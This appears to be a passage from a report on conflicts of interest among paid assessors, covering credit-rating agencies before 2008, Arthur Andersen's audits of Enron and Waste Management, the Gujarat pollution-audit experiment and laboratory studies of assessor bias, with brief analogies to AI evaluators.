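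The SEC's examiners found that agencies had let analytical managers discuss fees with clients, the Los Angeles Times reported in *SEC faults credit-rating companies*. The examiners also published staff messages that later became famous. One analyst complained that the agency's model captured less than half of a deal's risk, then added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A manager hoped to be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". Another, quoted by the finance magazine CFO, wrote that staffing problems made it hard "to deliver the value that justifies our fees".

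Understaffing comes up in all three inquiries, and the Commission noted that it coincided with record profits. It also affected the models. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings until 2005, told a House Oversight Committee hearing on the agencies in October 2008 that S&P had developed a better model from a much larger set of loans by 2004 but never used it. S&P already rated nearly every mortgage deal, so a better model would not have brought in more revenue. When Moody's and S&P tightened their mortgage models in 2006, they mostly left existing ratings unchanged, and the Senate investigators concluded that this delayed thousands of downgrades.

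In October 2007 Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told the board that the firm had safeguards against teams lowering standards to win market share, but that these did not solve the problem. He warned that unchecked competition of this kind could endanger the whole financial system.

### Downgrades, losses and settlements

Moody's gave its top rating, Aaa, to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83 per cent of them. Phil Angelides, chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, gave those figures at a June 2010 hearing covered in ThinkAdvisor's *Warren Buffett Testifies at FCIC Hearing* (2010). Moody's issued 9,029 Aaa ratings to mortgage securities in 2006, while only six private-sector companies in the United States held one in early 2010.

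Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime securities within a few days in July 2007. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDOs. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had originally been rated AAA. By mid-2008, AAA mortgage securities issued in 2007 were trading at half their face value, according to Heitfield (2017).

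Downgrades and panic prices do not, however, measure what investors eventually lost, because a downgrade is a change of opinion and prices may recover. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked what mortgage securities without government backing paid up to the end of 2013. Those rated AAA had lost 2.3 per cent on average, and the subprime ones among them did particularly well. Losses across all ratings came to less than $350 billion, or about 6.5 per cent of the securities' pre-crisis value, according to the NBER summary, *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*.

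That doesn't clear the agencies, because investors had bought AAA bonds as almost free of risk, and an average loss of 2.3 per cent is large by that standard. The study also concerns RMBS, whereas the agencies' worst ratings were on CDOs. As the ten-pool example shows, moderate losses on mortgages can leave the AAA bonds from RMBS unharmed and wipe out those from CDOs. So the common summary of the crisis, that "the AAA mortgage ratings were worthless", is wrong for most RMBS but much nearer the truth for CDOs built from BBB layers.

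The US Justice Department sued S&P for fraud in 2013. S&P's lawyers argued that its public promises of independence and objectivity were "puffery", meaning sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on, but the judge rejected the argument. In February 2015 S&P settled with the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia for $1.375 billion. It did not admit breaking the law, but it signed a statement of facts acknowledging that its decisions on when to test and introduce updates to its CDO model had depended partly on how the updates would affect its business with issuers.

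Moody's settled in January 2017 for about $864 million, also without admitting liability. It acknowledged that it had rated some structured securities Aaa using a more lenient standard than it had published, and had not told the whole market. S&P's admission is more useful for judging the effect of client payment because it connects the commercial motive to a particular decision about rating method.

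### Were the models simply wrong?

The agencies said they had made an honest mistake about house prices. Nicolas Weill, who led the team at Moody's that monitored existing mortgage ratings, told the Commission that in early 2007 Moody's believed the residential mortgage-backed securities it had rated had enough protection against losses (*Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, 2010). In 2005 the firm had held that there was no national housing bubble. Warren Buffett, whose company was a large shareholder in Moody's, testified that nearly everyone in the country had made the same mistake.

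The Senate investigators found little data on how the newer kinds of risky mortgage performed, or on how any mortgages performed when house prices stagnated or fell. Some people noticed this at the time. PIMCO, one of the largest investment funds in the country, stopped taking on new CDOs, and one of its managing directors, Scott Simon, complained that the agencies were applying lax methods to loans with almost no track record. The Commission recounts this in *The Madness*, another chapter of its report.

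The best evidence for honest error is that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the safest-looking CDO layers and lost heavily on them. A bank that knew those bonds were bad would have wanted to sell them, so at least some of the people arranging the deals must have believed the models. This is weaker evidence about the agencies, which didn't have to hold what they rated.

Defenders of the agencies also point out that issuers pay for ratings of ordinary company bonds, and those ratings held up much better. Payment by the issuer therefore can't fully explain why the mortgage ratings failed. It may still be part of the explanation, because mortgage deals gave the payer more power. A few banks brought deal after deal, and they could redesign a security until it just met the requirements for AAA, whereas an ordinary company can't rebuild its business to suit a rating model.

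Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, gave evidence that fits both explanations. Asked about a 2005 decision on how to rate CDOs, he said he had not felt that Moody's was getting the ratings wrong, but did think it was "not allocating nearly enough resources to get the ratings right". An analyst can sincerely believe a rating while working for a firm that has no commercial reason to check it. Raiter's unused model and S&P's admission about its CDO updates support the same interpretation. This evidence suggests that the conflict of interest mostly worked by making it profitable to leave errors in the models, and that outright lying about individual bonds was probably a smaller part of the problem. Having someone other than the issuers pay for ratings would have removed that reason for delay, but would not have supplied the missing data on falling house prices.

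Neither of the 2011 reports chose between the two explanations. The Senate investigators listed the pursuit of market share, pressure from banks, inaccurate models and inadequate resources as causes, and added that regulations tied to ratings had encouraged everyone to seek high grades. The Commission's list is similar. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) put the lack of SEC oversight first. Six Democrats on the Commission endorsed its report and four Republicans dissented, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*. But three of the Republicans also blamed erroneous ratings in a joint dissent, so the disagreement was mostly about other causes of the crisis.

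### The limits of subpoenaed evidence

All these investigators started from ratings that had failed. Nobody demanded the emails behind a decade of company bond ratings that turned out well, and those emails may show bankers applying just as much pressure and analysts criticizing their employers just as harshly. Without them, it is impossible to tell how unusual the pressure at the mortgage desks was. The investigators also selected striking messages to publish from an enormous number.

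Even an incriminating email seldom shows that commercial pressure changed a rating. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman in 2008, said that it would take more evidence to tie any one message to a specific problem. The S&P email about the lost mortgage deal shows how strong the temptation was, but it also shows that S&P kept its stricter requirement and lost the deal. Measuring the effect of pressure would require knowing what rating the same analyst would have given the same bond if no client had been paying, which investigators cannot obtain by subpoena.

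## The official record of Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen had a unit of technical specialists who advised its audit teams, and one of them, Carl Bass, objected to accounting that the Enron team allowed. His objections suggest what the team might have decided without pressure from the client. The mortgage inquiries could not establish what rating an analyst would have given without such pressure.

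Two inquiries from 2002 supply much of the detail. Enron's board commissioned Powers, Troubh and Winokur's *Report of Investigation* (2002), which examined the company's dealings with partnerships run by its own executives. The three could not compel anyone outside the company to talk, and they saw only some of Andersen's working papers. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on subpoenaed documents and interviews with 13 directors.

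### Booking future profits at once

Enron sold contracts to deliver gas and electricity years ahead. Suppose it signed a ten-year contract on which it expected to earn $1 million a year. Under ordinary accounting, it would record $1 million of profit each year. Under "mark-to-market" accounting, it could record nearly the whole $10 million in the year it signed, after a discount for the delay in receiving the money.

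That method works well for shares that have a price on an exchange. Much of what Enron sold had no market price, so the profit depended on Enron's own forecasts. If the contract in the example earns only $0.6 million a year, Enron has reported about $4 million that it will never receive, and years may pass before anyone can prove it. The contract also adds nothing to the next year's profit, so Enron has to sign another one just as large to report the same profit again.

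Fox News, citing internal Andersen documents, reported that Enron wanted to show a $50 million gain in 2000 on a deal with the video-rental chain Blockbuster. Bass questioned it. That May, Enron's directors heard that two divisions disagreed about how to value energy contracts, and they did not object when the company chose the more aggressive model. After the bankruptcy, Enron announced that it might have to reduce the stated value of its assets by $24 billion.

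### Hiding losses in partnerships

Enron needed an investment-grade credit rating to finance its trading, so it had a strong motive to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. It could do so through special purpose entities, which are companies set up for a narrow task. The rules let Enron treat such an entity as a separate business if an outsider put in at least 3 per cent of the entity's assets, kept that money at risk and controlled the entity.

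Much of the "outside" money came from two partnerships called LJM1 and LJM2. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran both with the board's approval.

Suppose Enron holds $100 million of shares in a start-up and fears that they will fall. It creates an entity with $3 million from LJM2 and $97 million of Enron's own stock, and the entity promises to compensate Enron for any loss on the shares. The shares then drop to $40 million. Enron records a $60 million loss and a $60 million payment due from the entity, so it reports no loss. But the entity can pay only with Enron stock, so Enron is in effect insuring itself. If Enron's stock has meanwhile halved, the entity's assets are worth less than the $60 million it owes.

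Enron did this on a large scale in 2000 with four entities called the Raptors. LJM2 put $30 million into each, and Enron arranged for LJM2 to get back about $40 million within six months. Powers and colleagues found that the Raptors supplied $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. The scheme inflated earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

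By late 2000, Enron's stock and the investments were falling, and two of the Raptors could no longer cover what they owed. Andersen's team let Enron combine the four Raptors so that the healthier ones hid the shortfall. Andersen's own experts called this a "black-and-white" violation of accounting rules, according to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005).

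### Adviser, internal auditor and outside auditor

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron, the routine checking that a company's own staff usually do, and Enron called the combination an "integrated audit". Most of Enron's directors found Andersen's close involvement reassuring, but a former chief accountant of the SEC told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the arrangement was a "terrible idea".

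Andersen was also auditing deals on which it had advised Enron. It billed Enron $5.7 million, on top of its regular audit fees, for work on the LJM partnerships and an earlier one called Chewco, and it helped design the Raptors. An auditor who rejected those deals would have been telling Enron that Andersen's advice was bad.

Former Andersen staff also worked at Enron, and the best-known of them raised concerns about its accounting, which complicates the usual worry that a company's hiring from its auditor weakens the auditor's independence. Sherron Watkins had once worked at Andersen under David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit. In August 2001 she warned Enron's chairman that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals", and she also took her concerns to Andersen.

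Andersen's own annual reviews in 1999 and 2000 put Enron in the "maximum" risk category, and one listed "form over substance transactions" among the reasons. In his notes for a February 1999 briefing of the board's audit committee, Duncan wrote that many of Enron's practices "push limits". A colleague's lawyer later confirmed that the partners had discussed this with the directors. Andersen did not recommend any change, and no director asked for one. Investors saw only a clean audit opinion and none of these warnings.

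On 5 February 2001, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and described Enron's mark-to-market earnings as "intelligent gambling". According to Fox News, they also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. They concluded that Andersen had suitable people and procedures to manage the risk and kept the client. A week later, Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen would issue a clean opinion.

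### The removal of Carl Bass

Carl Bass worked in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised audit teams on difficult accounting questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* recounts that from 1999 he sent emails objecting to the way Enron recognised income on some deals and used its own stock to back others. Enron executives complained about him to Duncan. An Andersen executive wrote "Client sees need to replace Carl" in a note that congressional investigators later released. Andersen took Bass off the account in March 2001.

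Prosecutors later alleged that Andersen's Enron team had contravened accounting methods approved by the firm's specialists. If so, the specialists had the right answer, but no rule made the client team follow it. Enron's directors said that nobody told them about Bass's removal. They had regularly given Andersen the chance to speak without management in the room. But when a senator asked the audit committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, whether he had ever heard an auditor admit to being too close to management, he said no, and that such auditors "would not last very long".

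Bass, Andersen's most persistent internal critic of Enron's accounting, had earlier approved some of it. Texas regulators revoked his licence over Enron's 1997 and 1998 audits, in which he and two colleagues had approved leaving two entities off Enron's balance sheet. State administrative judges found "serious mistakes in professional judgment", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The accountants fought the penalties for years, but an appeals court upheld the regulators' procedure, JD Supra reports.

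### From restatement to the Supreme Court

On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a $544 million after-tax charge connected with LJM2 and disclosed that it was reducing shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Most of that reduction corrected an accounting treatment of the Raptors that Andersen had accepted but in September decided was wrong.

On 8 November Enron said it would restate its accounts back to 1997, because Chewco and an LJM1 entity had never had enough outside money at risk to satisfy the 3 per cent rule. The restatement cut reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $508 million, about a fifth. Rating agencies downgraded Enron to junk later that month, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

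Meanwhile, Andersen had been destroying documents. On 9 October one of its lawyers, Nancy Temple, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". The next day a partner, Michael Odom, urged staff at a training meeting to follow the firm's document policy, adding that if a file was destroyed in the normal course and a lawsuit was filed the day after, "that's great". Temple suggested reminding the Enron team of the policy, and on 23 October Duncan told the team to comply with it. Staff then shredded paper and deleted files on a large scale. They continued after the SEC opened a formal investigation on 30 October, and stopped only when its subpoena reached Andersen and Duncan's secretary wrote "No more shredding" on 9 November.

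In March 2002 prosecutors charged Andersen with one count of persuading its employees to withhold or alter documents needed for official proceedings, but did not charge it over its audits. The jury reported that it was deadlocked after seven days of deliberation, then convicted the firm after three more days. By then many clients had left. In August Texas revoked Andersen's licence (Accounting Today, *Texas Board Yanks Andersen's License*, 2002), and the firm gave up auditing listed companies.

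The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction on 31 May 2005. The law applied to anyone who "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuades others to withhold documents, and the Court held that this covers only people who are conscious of doing wrong. But the trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen sincerely believed its conduct was lawful. At the prosecution's request, the judge had also removed the word "dishonestly" from the definition of "corruptly" and added that intending to "impede" the government's fact-finding was enough. The instructions also led jurors to believe that they could convict without connecting the shredding to any particular proceeding that Andersen had in mind.

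The Supreme Court ruled only that the jury had convicted Andersen under the wrong test, and it sent the case back to the lower courts. It did not find Andersen innocent, although people sometimes say it cleared the firm, and it did not rule that the shredding was lawful. The case did not concern the quality of Enron's audits.

### The earlier case of Waste Management

Andersen had a large failure before Enron. In February 1998 Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that Andersen had audited since before 1971, admitted overstating its pre-tax earnings by $1.43 billion. The SEC's *In the Matter of Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001) traces how that happened through four successive audits. Andersen settled without admitting or denying the findings.

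Until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer at Waste Management since it went public had been an Andersen auditor. In 1991 the company froze the audit fee Andersen charged its headquarters but let the firm earn more from "special work". Over the next seven years Andersen billed headquarters $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other services, while a sister firm, Andersen Consulting, billed about $6 million more. Robert Allgyer, the partner in charge of the audit, was also the marketing director of Andersen's Chicago office. Andersen considered its billings to Waste Management when setting his pay.

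In the 1993 audit, Allgyer's team found $128 million of errors, enough to cut net income before special items by 12 per cent. The company refused to correct them. Allgyer consulted senior partners, as Andersen's rules required. Under Andersen's manual, they should have counted all the errors accumulated over the years, but the partners counted only those that arose in 1993. On that method, an error that grows by $2 million a year for six years counts as $2 million instead of $12 million. The partners judged the resulting total too small to matter and approved a clean opinion, and the managing partner of the whole firm agreed.

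In return, Waste Management's executives signed a plan to improve their accounting and write off the old errors, mostly over five to seven years, but they largely failed to follow it. In 1995 they set $160 million of expenses and old errors against an unrelated one-time gain without telling investors. Months later Andersen objected in a memorandum that the company was using such gains to "bury charges", but it also approved the 1996 accounts, which showed a profit of $192 million and were later corrected to a loss of $39 million.

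Waste Management is a clearer case of inflation than Enron. Andersen found specific errors in Waste Management's accounts, calculated their size and still signed off on them. It had rated Enron as a high-risk client, but that is not the same as finding that Enron's accounts were false, and Andersen could say that it thought the accounting was aggressive but allowable.

The SEC also identified a pressure on auditors that has little to do with fees. Once an auditor has approved bad accounts, it must either approve them again or force a correction that exposes the error in its earlier opinion. Each clean opinion therefore makes it harder for the auditor to be honest the following year. Replacing the auditor would remove this pressure, but paying the same auditor from a neutral fund would not.

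### Testing the usual lesson

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress largely acted on the usual view that Enron bought Andersen's approval with consulting fees, and barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The record supports part of that view. Partners deciding whether to keep a troublesome client knew what fees it might bring in, and at Waste Management the lead auditor's pay depended partly on extra billings. But none of this shows a partner approving a particular accounting treatment to protect consulting income. Enron was also paying Andersen $25 million a year for the audit alone, and could have taken that away too. A ban on consulting would have stopped Andersen from reviewing its own advice, but Enron would still have been one of its largest clients.

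Accounting standards were also weak. An entity could pass the 3 per cent test while the company that created it carried nearly all the risk, so an honest auditor might have had to accept some arrangements that misled investors. The weak standards are only a partial excuse, because Chewco, the LJM1 entity and the combined Raptors failed even those lenient rules.

Enron's managers also deceived people. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships, far more than he had led the board to expect. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron had secretly promised to protect the partnerships from losses on three assets it "sold" to them. They could not tell whether the error in Chewco's case came from carelessness at Enron or Andersen, or from an Enron executive putting his own interests first. Andersen declined to discuss the case with them. Its public reply, printed in Accountancy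 Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002), dismissed their work as a "self-review" meant to shift blame from Enron's leaders. The complaint has some merit, since Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee, although he took no part in judging the board. But Andersen's own files contained warnings, which Enron's deceit can't explain.

The way Andersen was organised probably mattered as much as the fees. One objection to DeAngelo's theory is that the people closest to a client gain most from keeping it, and Bass's removal fits that objection. If the objection is right, the remedy is to give the specialists a veto. But a veto might not be enough, because in the Waste Management case the senior partners could have stopped the audit opinion and chose not to. The February 2001 meeting on Enron also involved far more people than a single audit team.

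### Why reputation did not prevent it

Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had thousands of clients besides Enron, so by DeAngelo's reasoning it should have been among the hardest auditors to corrupt. Even $100 million a year from Enron was small compared with the rest of Andersen's business, and Andersen eventually lost all of that business.

One explanation is that the partners did not expect exposure to do the firm so much damage. The SEC's penalty over Waste Management was $7 million, which CNNfn's *Andersen wrong on audits* (2001) described as the largest ever imposed on a Big Five firm. Enron paid Andersen that much every seven weeks. The partners decided to keep Enron four months before that settlement, but they had known since 1998 that Waste Management's accounts were wrong, and Andersen had kept winning business. An obstruction charge finished the firm,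 and no partner weighing up Enron's accounts in 2000 could have estimated that loss. The partners may also have believed that they were managing a risk and not helping with a fraud, in which case they never made the calculation the theory describes.

Andersen's failure with Enron refutes the claim that a large auditor with a valuable name can always be trusted, but one case can't establish how often such auditors give in to clients, or whether Andersen would have acted differently if it had sold Enron no consulting. Andersen's rivals also sold consulting to their audit clients, and most of those clients did not collapse. As with the mortgage ratings, investigators read the files only because something had failed, so the record omits any audits in which a partner sided with someone like Bass.

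## Experiments that changed who pays or chooses the assessor

An experimenter can give comparable assessors the same work on different terms, which the investigators of Enron and the mortgage ratings could not do. The most realistic experiment of this kind involved pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change who chose and paid the auditors at about half the plants in their study.

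### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers sued the Gujarat government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the state's High Court ordered polluting factories to have outside audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the regulator.

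The court had foreseen conflicts of interest. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. Compulsory rotation, which three former SEC chairmen had recommended to Congress for auditors of American companies, was therefore already in force, but it didn't help much. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often weren't taking all the measurements.

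The study covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that met the criteria for a compulsory private audit. The researchers randomly chose about half for the new system and randomly assigned an auditor to each of those plants. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool and nothing from the plant. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by these rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

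Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old system. For suspended particulates (roughly, soot and dust), auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73 per cent as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59 per cent of them over the limit. The colleges' readings didn't bunch just below the limit, as they would have if plants had been aiming to finish just inside it.

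Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some plants in both groups never filed a report, and adjusting for how they differed from those that did lowers the estimated cut to 19 points. Some auditors still understated pollution under the new system. At the reformed plants, 39 per cent of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

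In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked at a plant under the reformed system. The terms of work therefore changed what these auditors reported, whether or not better auditors had volunteered for the better-paid work.

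### What the plants did next

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system than at the others. J-PAL, the research network that helped run the trial, describes this as a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but the paper shows a clear fall only for water. Part of the difference also comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. If their highest readings are capped, it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

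The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because nearly all the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 10 per cent for plants at up to one and a half times the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution where a regulator was willing to act on them, and there is little reason to expect the same result without such a regulator.

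### Why the parts can't be separated

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test random assignment, higher fees and rechecks separately, and they argue that the changes depended on one another anyway. Without rechecks, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. Without random assignment, plants could still seek out auditors known to be lenient. The old fee would not have covered the cost of taking the measurements, even with random assignment.

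There is tentative evidence about two of the parts, accuracy pay and rechecks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the other plants, when accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, unless something else changed at those plants at the same time. The evidence on rechecks is more tentative. Audit firms that had recently faced a recheck reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they expected rechecks there too.

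The 80 per cent figure measures the combined effect of all the changes, so the Gujarat experiment can't show that either a neutral fund or random assignment makes assessors honest on its own. The researchers also raised the pool's money themselves, so they didn't test whether firms would tolerate a levy, which matters for any plan to pay AI evaluators from a pooled fund.

Gujarat adopted only some of the reforms tested in the trial. From 2015 its software assigned auditors at random and the regulator set their fees, but 3ie found that by 2019 officials were still reading the reports at their desks instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the regulator had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. The new system therefore lacked the rechecks that the researchers had used to detect false reports, so its audits may have been less accurate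 than those in the trial.

Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on similar schemes but changed nothing. National rules followed on 29 August 2025 (Law and Other Things, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*). They provide for random assignment and bar auditors with financial or family ties to a project (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will still need repeat audits by regulators and pooled fees, so that firms don't pay their auditors directly.

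### Bias that assessors don't intend

An auditor who makes up a reading knows that it is false. Company auditors and rating analysts, however, mostly make judgements, and they can favour a client while believing that they are being fair. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that auditors were mostly honest but that objectivity was "psychologically impossible" as long as clients hired and fired them.

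Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors' judgments depend on who hires them. In the experiment, 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms each read five invented cases in which a company proposed accounting that stretched the rules. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for a potential outside investor. Those who read that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, and the others 21 per cent. The gap is a little over a third of a standard deviation, or two extra approvals when five auditors judge five cases each.

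The effect was modest, and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, showed a difference in the same direction that was not statistically significant. But the conditions were unfavourable to bias. There was no real client, no money was at stake, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". All the participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, after its conviction, and several worried about how its fate reflected on them.

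Moore and colleagues ran two further experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, to test whether people could drop the bias when they had reason to. Volunteers worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents privately estimated the company's value and earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

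The agents' pay varied too. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their side's gains, and some the chance of future business from their client, but the type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. Moore and colleagues concluded that working for someone mattered more than being paid by results. The evidence for this is weak, because splitting 56 agents among six groups leaves only nine or ten in each, too few to rule out a moderate effect of pay. There is firmer evidence that a flat fee did not remove the bias. In the third experiment every agent received a flat fee, and the two sides' estimates were still about $5 million apart. Whether agents had chatted with their clients or never met them made no significant difference.

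### The same files, scored for opposite sides

Prosecutors and defence lawyers in the United States hire psychologists to judge how dangerous an offender is, and the two sides' experts often disagree. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that court records can't show whether being hired by one side biases the experts, because lawyers look for experts who already share their view. It is similarly hard to tell whether a favourable credit rating comes from an issuer shopping among agencies or from an agency inflating its rating.

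In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues removed the lawyers' choice of expert. They paid 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score old case files, and misled them about which side had asked for the work. According to Big Think, everyone scored the same four files. On two standard instruments, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores were normally distributed, a gap of that size would put the average prosecution expert's score for an offender above those of about 80 per cent of the defence experts.

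Those are the largest gaps, and Murrie and colleagues claim an effect only for some experts. But these were professionals using scoring rules meant to limit personal judgement. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers later sent participants their scores for comparison, and the participants still did not see themselves as biased. Most professions require a declaration of impartiality, but it offers little protection if the people signing it can't detect their own bias.

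### Letting investors choose, and loyalty to other auditors

If assessors favour the side they work for, the obvious remedy is to have them work for the people who rely on the assessment. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, built laboratory markets in which they varied who could hire and fire the auditor. They could count violations of independence directly, which nobody can do in a real audit. Auditors committed fewer violations when investors, rather than managers, did the hiring and firing. The experiment tests the effect of who chooses the assessor more directly than the Gujarat package does, but real shareholders would find it harder to act together, and some might prefer a flattering audit.

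King (2002), in *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game*, disputes the claim that auditors can't be impartial. Students played either a manager, who chose how much of investors' money to steal, or an auditor, who guessed the amount. A higher guess meant a more thorough audit, which cost the auditor more. Some managers could send their auditors reassuring messages and let them watch the early rounds, when it was easy to look honest. These auditors became too trusting, and the managers stole more.

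King then gave some auditors a reason to care about one another's opinion. They got to know each other during the instructions and learned that the group would find out at the end who had incurred the largest damages for missed fraud. Their extra trust disappeared, although the payoffs were the same. The sample in King's 2000 draft was only 44 pairs, 11 in each of the four versions of the game, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale before anyone relies on it.

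King's experiment also addresses a slightly different question, because its auditors earned a flat fee and lost money by trusting a thief. Their mistake was gullibility more than a wish to please a client. Group loyalty also helps only if the group is ashamed of the right thing, which in King's game was missing fraud. Andersen's partners were also a close group, but when Carl Bass resisted Enron's accounting, the firm took him off the account.

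### Disclosing the conflict

Regulators often require only that an assessor disclose its conflict of interest, expecting readers to discount what it says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse. In the experiment, 147 students played advisers or estimators in a game about the value of jars of coins. An adviser examined each jar closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw it for about ten seconds from a few feet away and earned money for guessing accurately.

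Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in half of those cases the estimator could read about this incentive in a prominent note on the adviser's report. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Adviser earns more when the estimate is | Conflict disclosed? | Average suggestion | Excess over adviser's own private estimate |
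|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | No conflict | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain offers two explanations in a doctoral dissertation with the same title. Advisers may expect readers to discount their advice and inflate it to compensate, or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Readers don't discount the advice enough. In another experiment from the dissertation, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Telling them that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers up or down did not significantly reduce its influence on those answers.

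However, the coin game left out pressures that might restrain a professional. Advisers had no reputation to lose, because they were anonymous and the experimenter shuffled their reports in every round, and estimators could not go to another adviser. Evidence from medicine, where several laws make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors, is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research finding that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, while a federal law left average payments about the same and concentrated them on fewer doctors.

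### How far the results travel

The laboratory subjects were students playing for a few dollars, but the company auditors and forensic experts were professionals, and they showed the same bias. Real auditors have far more than a $3 bonus to lose from a bad opinion, but also far more to gain from keeping the client, so higher stakes could increase or reduce the bias. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is in practice.

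The Gujarat experiment, by contrast, used real auditors, fees and penalties, but the job was unusually simple. An auditor could do it in three days a year, so little was lost by assigning a new one each year. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books, a regulator might assign the same one for several years. That would preserve the auditor's experience without letting the client threaten dismissal, though it would also give the two more time to become friendly.

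The reform also relied on a quantity that someone else could measure again ten days later. Such rechecks are good at catching assessors who skipped the work, but they are much less useful against the bias that Moore and Murrie studied, because a second assessor's view on a disputed judgement is also an opinion. Many of the conclusions AI evaluators reach are judgements of this sort. In these cases, a regulator can control whom the second assessor works for. For example, if a regulator had hired both experts in a criminal trial, neither would have had a side to favour.

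## What ratings data show, before and after reform

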